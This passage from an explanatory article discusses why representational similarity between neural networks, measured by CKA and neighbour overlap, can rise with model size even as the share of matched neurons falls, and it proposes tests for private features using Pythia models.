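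Larger models are usually trained on more data, but more data may not remove the differences between runs either. Shi and colleagues tested their proof about linear autoencoders on growing training sets. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met their criteria for matching neighbours, distances or CKA, however many examples they used. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 images, however, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

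### A smaller share of neurons and a higher similarity

The fraction of matched neurons can fall while CKA, which measures the similarity of whole representations, rises, because the fraction weights every neuron equally and CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance.

Suppose two small networks have 1,000 neurons each. They share 100 neurons with a variance of 1, and each has 900 private neurons with a variance of 0.2, unrelated to anything in the other network. Then

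CKA = 100 × 1² / (100 × 1² + 900 × 0.2²) = 100/136 ≈ 0.74.

Two larger networks have 4,000 neurons each, of which 200 are shared with a variance of 1 and 3,800 are private with a variance of 0.1. CKA is now 200/238, or 0.84. The score has risen even though the matched share of neurons has halved, from 10 to 5 percent, and the private share of the variance has risen slightly, from 64 to 66 percent. This is because each private neuron now has less variance, and CKA squares the variances, which makes small ones count for much less. Neighbour overlap should rise for a similar reason. Many weak private neurons together add nearly the same amount to the distance between any two inputs, so the shared neurons determine which inputs are close.

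The same combination could arise with no private content at all. Two networks that store the same 10,000 features in random directions score only about 0.09 with 1,000 neurons each, as in the earlier example, and would score 0.29 with 4,000 each. The score rises only because the features interfere with one another less. For β = 2, the model of competing features predicts that the same increase in neurons would halve the share of matched neurons. But that model assumes that the number of stored features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, in which case the score would not rise.

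Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, develop this second explanation. They treat each representation as a sum of directions for the attributes of an input, such as "animal" or "outdoors", plus noise. The inner product between two representations then has three parts:

inner product = shared attributes + interference between directions + noise.

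An input has the same attributes in every model, but the attributes' strengths and directions vary between models, as does the noise. If interference and noise are small, inputs that share many attributes are close together in every model, though differences in strength can still change the distances. That would explain why models agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on overall geometry. Wider models have room for directions that overlap less, so their inner products should depend more on which attributes the inputs share. Across 30 models, sparse autoencoders did find directions that overlapped less in wider models.

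Their account also predicts that models should disagree more on rare words. If noise comes from having seen too few examples, it should fall as one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones, at roughly the predicted rate. Larger models usually train on more text and see rare words more often, which could make them more similar even if size itself had no effect.

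But the framework, like the model of competing features, assumes that the attributes are common to all models. A private feature would have to appear in it as noise, so we can't infer from the rise in similarity whether private features exist.

Predicting one network's unmatched neurons from weighted sums of the other's activations would separate the two explanations better. If the networks mix the same features in different ways, this should work for most of the unmatched neurons, at least where interference is low, whereas it will fail if those neurons hold private content. Thobani and colleagues found that such predictions were poor immediately after each nonlinearity in image classifiers, which favours private content, but they tested only one size. Researchers could test whether the result changes with size by using the Pythia models that have ten seeds at each of five sizes. They would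 need many more inputs than a layer has neurons, because otherwise a weighted sum can fit anything.
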